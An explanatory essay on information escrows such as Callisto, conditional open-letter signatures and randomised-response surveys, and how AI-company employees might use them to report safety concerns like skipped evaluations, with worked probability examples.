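If several people had to report the same problem before anyone acted on it, false alarms would do less harm and the first person to notice the problem would run less risk. Lawyers and computer scientists have designed services called information escrows that work this way. An escrow holds a report in confidence and releases it only when a set condition is met, such as the arrival of a second matching report.

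*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed an escrow for sexual harassment complaints. A woman would deposit her complaint, and the escrow would forward it to the authorities only if somebody else accused the same man. The principle came partly from dating. At Yale in 2004, 773 people entered 5,143 names of people they were attracted to, and the computer revealed only the 856 pairs in which the attraction was mutual.

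A woman who deposits a complaint does not know whether she is the first or the second, so she can't be copying anyone, and this makes the reports better evidence. In the earlier calculation, two independent reports raised a sceptical listener's belief to 86%, compared with 79% when the second person had heard a famous first report.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university in which some professors harass between one and four students, using figures based on informal guesses by professors and students. 10% of victims would complain directly. If the university offered an escrow, 5% of those victims would use it instead, and so would 15% of the victims who would otherwise stay quiet.

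With the escrow available, each victim has a 9.5% chance of complaining directly and a 14% chance of using the escrow. If a professor has two victims, the chance of at least one direct complaint is 1 − 0.905², or 18.1%, and the chance that both use the escrow is 0.14², or 2%. So the university investigates him about 20% of the time, compared with 19% without the escrow. The chance of an investigation rises from 34% to 41% for a professor with four victims, but falls from 10% to 9.5% for a professor with only one, because there is no second victim whose complaint could match the one in escrow.

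About three-quarters of the escrowed complaints in the simulation never matched. When the escrow required three complaints instead of two, 97% never matched, and investigations became slightly rarer than with no escrow. The escrow was also slightly harmful if 70% of victims were willing to complain directly. An escrow is therefore most useful where most people are silent and several of them know about the same thing. At an AI company, it would suit reports of a skipped safety test better than a general fear of AI, which many employees already voice openly.

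### How Callisto matches reports

Callisto, an American nonprofit, runs the best-known escrow for sexual assault. Its first version, launched in 2015, let students save a dated record, send it to their university, or have the university notified only if another student named the same person. The current version, launched in 2021, sends matches to lawyers instead. Callisto made the change because many survivors did not trust the university offices or did not qualify for their help, according to its head, Tracy DeTomasi (Harris, 2023, *Interview with Tracy DeTomasi (Callisto)*).

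The current system works in five steps.

1. A student enters the state where the assault happened, her contact details and something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media account. A name is not enough, because many people can share one.
2. Her own computer encrypts the entry before sending it.
3. Callisto's database looks for other entries about the same person. If it finds one, the staff see a case number, the state and the student's school, but no names.
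4. A lawyer checks the match and contacts each student separately.
5. The lawyer explains what they can do and puts them in touch with each other if they want. They can go to the police or the university, sue, or do nothing.

In the encryption scheme described in *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018), a separate server turns the perpetrator's phone number into a code without learning the number. The same number always produces the same code, which defines a straight line on a graph. Each student's entry contains one point on that line, and the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is the key that unlocks the entries.

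For example, if the line is y = 3x + 7, the key is 7. One student's entry might contain the point (2, 13). Lines through that point can cross the y-axis at any height, so nobody can work out the key from that point alone. If a second student's entry contains (5, 22), the slope must be (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, and the line crosses the y-axis at 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. The numbers used in practice have up to 78 digits. A student who enters the same man twice from one account produces the same point both times, so she can't unlock anything by herself.

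Each entry has a further layer of encryption that only the lawyers can remove. A court can't force Callisto's staff to hand over something they can't read, and attorney-client privilege should protect what the lawyers read.

### Why matches are rare

According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, 15% of the records that students entered for matching that year found a match, compared with 10% since the launch. Only about 9% of undergraduates with access had ever visited the site, and students entered 30% of completed records for matching. If 15% of those matched, fewer than 5% of all completed records did.

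The New York Health Foundation, which funded a pilot, reported 280 new records the following year and said that 87 were "submitted into a match". This probably means that 87 records were entered for matching, not that 87 matches were found, because 87 is 31% of the records, almost exactly the share that students had entered for matching the year before.

DeTomasi told Harris that the newer version, then open to about 45 campuses, had a match rate of about 15%. Callisto has since opened it to every college in the United States. Callisto's *Our Impact* mentions groups of three or more people who named the same perpetrator, but it does not give the total number of matches.

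Callisto also says that survivors who visited its site were six times more likely to report an assault than those who did not. Students already thinking about reporting have more reason to visit, so it's hard to know how much of the difference the site caused.

Low use of the system can explain why so few entries match. Callisto estimates that repeat offenders commit 90% of college assaults and that each assaults six times on average. If such a man has five other victims and each has a 3% chance of using the system, the chance that an entry matches is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, close to the rate Callisto reports. It would be 41% if 10% of victims used the system and 83% if 30% did. Matches are less likely when a man has fewer victims, and the average harasser had 2.3 targets in the labour arbitration cases that Ayres and Unkovic cite.

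Callisto contacts users only after a lawyer has verified a match, so a student whose entry doesn't match hears nothing. She may conclude that the man she named has no other victims and feel more alone than before, but hearing nothing is very weak evidence of that if few victims use the system. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that he has five other victims and a 40% chance that he has none. If 3% of victims use the system, hearing nothing should lower her 60% only to 56%. If 30% use it, hearing nothing should lower it to 20%. Hearing nothing therefore becomes more discouraging as more victims use the system.

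An entry can help even if it never matches another. Doleac (2026) points out in *A Terrible Human Problem* that many victims wait months or years to report, so a dated record written soon after the assault can preserve evidence.

Matching reports would be harder in an escrow for AI safety, because a skipped test has no unique identifier, such as a phone number, to match on. One engineer might write that her team had no time to finish an evaluation, while another writes that a manager approved a release early. Somebody would have to notice that they were describing the same event. The two reports might also differ in seriousness. Ayres and Unkovic warn that if an escrow pairs a grave accusation with a trivial one, the person who made the grave one is almost as exposed as if she had spoken alone.

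### Signing only if others sign

The same principle works for an open letter. Organisers can collect conditional signatures, which stay private until an agreed number of people have signed.

Suppose ten employees want to criticise their company, but each will speak only after a certain number of others have. If these thresholds are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10, all ten stay silent because nobody will speak first.

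Now an organiser promises to publish their letter only if at least four people sign. Each signer knows the letter won't appear without at least three other names, so everyone with a threshold of 3 or lower signs. Four people have such a threshold, so the organiser publishes the letter.

| Signatures needed for publication | Employees willing to sign | Does the letter appear? |
| --- | --- | --- |
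| 2 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | 7 | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 8 | 8 | Yes |
| 9 | 8 | No |
| 10 | 9 | No |

The letter fails with a target of 2 or 3 because signers would have too little company, and with a target of 9 or 10 because too few people are willing to sign. Targets of 5 and 6 are the safest, because the letter would still appear if one willing person were away. Once any successful letter is public, others can see the names and join until eight people have signed.

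An ordinary cascade needs enough willing people at every step, but a conditional letter needs only one target that enough people would accept. Such a target may not exist. If the ten thresholds were 1 through 10, the letter would fall one signature short of any target. A target of 5, for instance, would attract only the four people with thresholds of 4 or lower.

The organiser doesn't know anyone's threshold, so has to guess a good target. In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018) instead let each person choose how large the group must be, themselves included, before the system releases their name. If three people choose 2, 3 and 5, it releases nothing. If a fourth person then chooses 3, it releases every name except that of the person who chose 5. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want a group of 50,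 or even 500, because one or two companions would offer little protection.

Rajan and colleagues set Callisto's threshold at two for every user because they thought it unreasonable to ask people in distress to choose one. Engineers planning a letter are probably better able to choose their own.

Until the letter appears, the organiser holds a secret list of discontented employees, which their company might want to see. Arun and colleagues propose dividing the encrypted list among several independent organisations so that no minority of them could read it. Rajan and colleagues doubt that people would trust such a group as readily as a single organisation they can hold responsible.

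### Surveys that protect a "yes"

A survey can show employees how many of them share a concern without anybody having to go first. But employees may not answer honestly if their managers might see the replies. To protect them, a computer can change some "no" answers to "yes" at random before recording them. Anyone whose recorded answer is "yes" can then plausibly say that the computer changed it.

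Suppose a company asks 400 engineers whether their team has skipped a required safety test, and the computer changes 20% of the "no" answers. If 60 engineers answer "yes" and 340 answer "no", the computer changes 68 of the "no" answers and records 128 "yes" answers, or 32%. If t is the true share of "yes" answers, then

0.32 = t + 0.2 × (1 − t),

so t = (0.32 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.15. The company learns that 15% of its engineers answered "yes", which is correct, although more than half of the recorded "yes" answers came from people who had said "no".

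The margin of error would be about six percentage points, much smaller than the 20 points for a list experiment with the same number of engineers, but the protection is weaker. A manager who knows only the overall rate would put the chance that a particular engineer had said "yes" at 15%, but would raise it to 47% after seeing a recorded "yes". Changing more of the "no" answers would protect people better but make the estimate less precise. The engineers also have to believe that the computer changes some "no" answers.

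Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath tested this method in telephone surveys of workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer. With it, workers reported physical and sexual harassment several times as often as they did when asked directly. Reports of threats rose by less. So at least some workers had been hiding their experiences in ordinary surveys. A garment worker who fears her supervisor is in a very different position from an AI researcher with valuable skills, but both might give a safer answer if they thought their employer could trace it.

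### What AI staff can use in 2026

AI staff can already use some services of this kind. The nonprofit Psst.org stores insiders' disclosures and matches them with those of other people. As with Callisto, the chance of a match depends on how many others use the service, but Psst.org has far fewer potential users. If four colleagues also saw a worrying test result and each has a 5% chance of using the service, an engineer who deposits a report has a 19% chance of a match.

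AIWI, the nonprofit that collected the cases of AI insiders, directs people to lawyers who specialise in whistleblowing and work for free, and recommends talking to one before raising a concern, even inside the company. Legal advice can make speaking first less frightening even without any matching, and it might have done so for Zelda Perkins. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter for free. AIWI's case histories cover people who spoke out, so they can't show how many insiders got legal advice and then decided to stay silent.

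Verified anonymous signatures are the protection AI staff have used most visibly. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed the February 2026 letter without giving their names. Among the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter, current employees needed anonymity most. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, according to AIWI. The OpenAI signers who gave their names had all left the company.

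Companies also run internal hotlines. OpenAI's has been open since April 2024, well before California began to require anonymous channels. There seem to be no public figures on how many people at AI companies have used these channels or what happened afterwards. Boeing has disclosed the increase in reports to its safety channel, so a company can publish such information without exposing anyone.

AIWI judged that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in all 16 anonymous cases it collected. This is weak evidence that hotlines fail in general, because employees whose companies resolved their complaints would have had little reason to call a journalist.

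A hotline usually doesn't connect callers who report the same concern. A company could tell each caller how many others had raised the same concern, but the callers would have to trust its count. Ayres and Unkovic think an escrow should be legally separate from any employer it covers. Otherwise the employer might pressure the people running the escrow to look through unmatched complaints, or might fear that a court would hold it responsible for ignoring those complaints.

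### False reports and fishing

Two employees with a grudge could also agree to falsely accuse the same manager, and Ayres and Unkovic accept that such a plot might be harder to detect in an escrow than in open complaints. Matching reports should therefore start an investigation, not settle it. If the reports allege a skipped test, an investigator could check them against the company's records.

DeTomasi responds to worries about false reports by saying that Callisto keeps everything confidential. She told Harris about an Instagram account that accused a university quarterback and collected messages from other people. The account closed within two weeks, and its creators faced a million-dollar lawsuit. An unmatched entry in Callisto, whether true or false, does not damage anyone's reputation.

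The accused can also misuse an escrow. A manager might sign a conditional letter just to find out who else had signed. Arun and colleagues would link every entry to a real identity and reveal all the names in a group at once, so the manager's name would appear on a letter criticising her own company. Her false signature could still do harm, because a letter with a target of five might appear with only four genuine signers, each with one fewer ally than the organiser had promised.

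People might also stop listening to anyone who reports alone. Ayres and Unkovic worry that a harasser could become safe until a second woman accused him. In AI, one engineer with the test results may have all the evidence a regulator needs, and waiting for a matching complaint could be a serious mistake if her company plans to release the model next week. Ayres and Unkovic would let people withdraw a complaint from escrow and make it directly at any time.

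### Small teams and dangerous secrets

If only five people saw a test result and two of them report it, their employer has five suspects, even if the reports are encrypted. The timing of a report can narrow the list further. To make timing less revealing, Arun and colleagues suggest that companies register all employees with an escrow when they join, and that the escrow add fake entries at random times. Staff would also be safer avoiding work computers, since OpenAI reportedly searched internal messages to trace leaks.

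Randomised surveys protect people less in small teams. In the example above, an engineer with a recorded "yes" still has a 53% chance of having said "no". But if all five members of a team have a recorded "yes", and their answers are independent, the chance that all five said "no" is 0.53⁵, or about 4%. Their manager could be about 96% sure that somebody had complained. A company could avoid this by publishing results only for larger groups.

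A store of reports about AI could also attract spies and criminals if it contained questions that make a model give dangerous answers, or details of how a company guards its weights. An AI escrow could reduce this risk by following the design of Callisto, whose matching system needs only the few facts that could connect two people and is separate from the log where survivors can describe what happened. The escrow could ask for only the name of the model, the date and the general type of problem, and the employee could keep the technical details until a regulator asks for them.

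Even those few facts may be confidential. The American laws that protect reports to regulators might not cover an employee who gives a company secret to a nonprofit, so she would still need a lawyer's advice before using the escrow.
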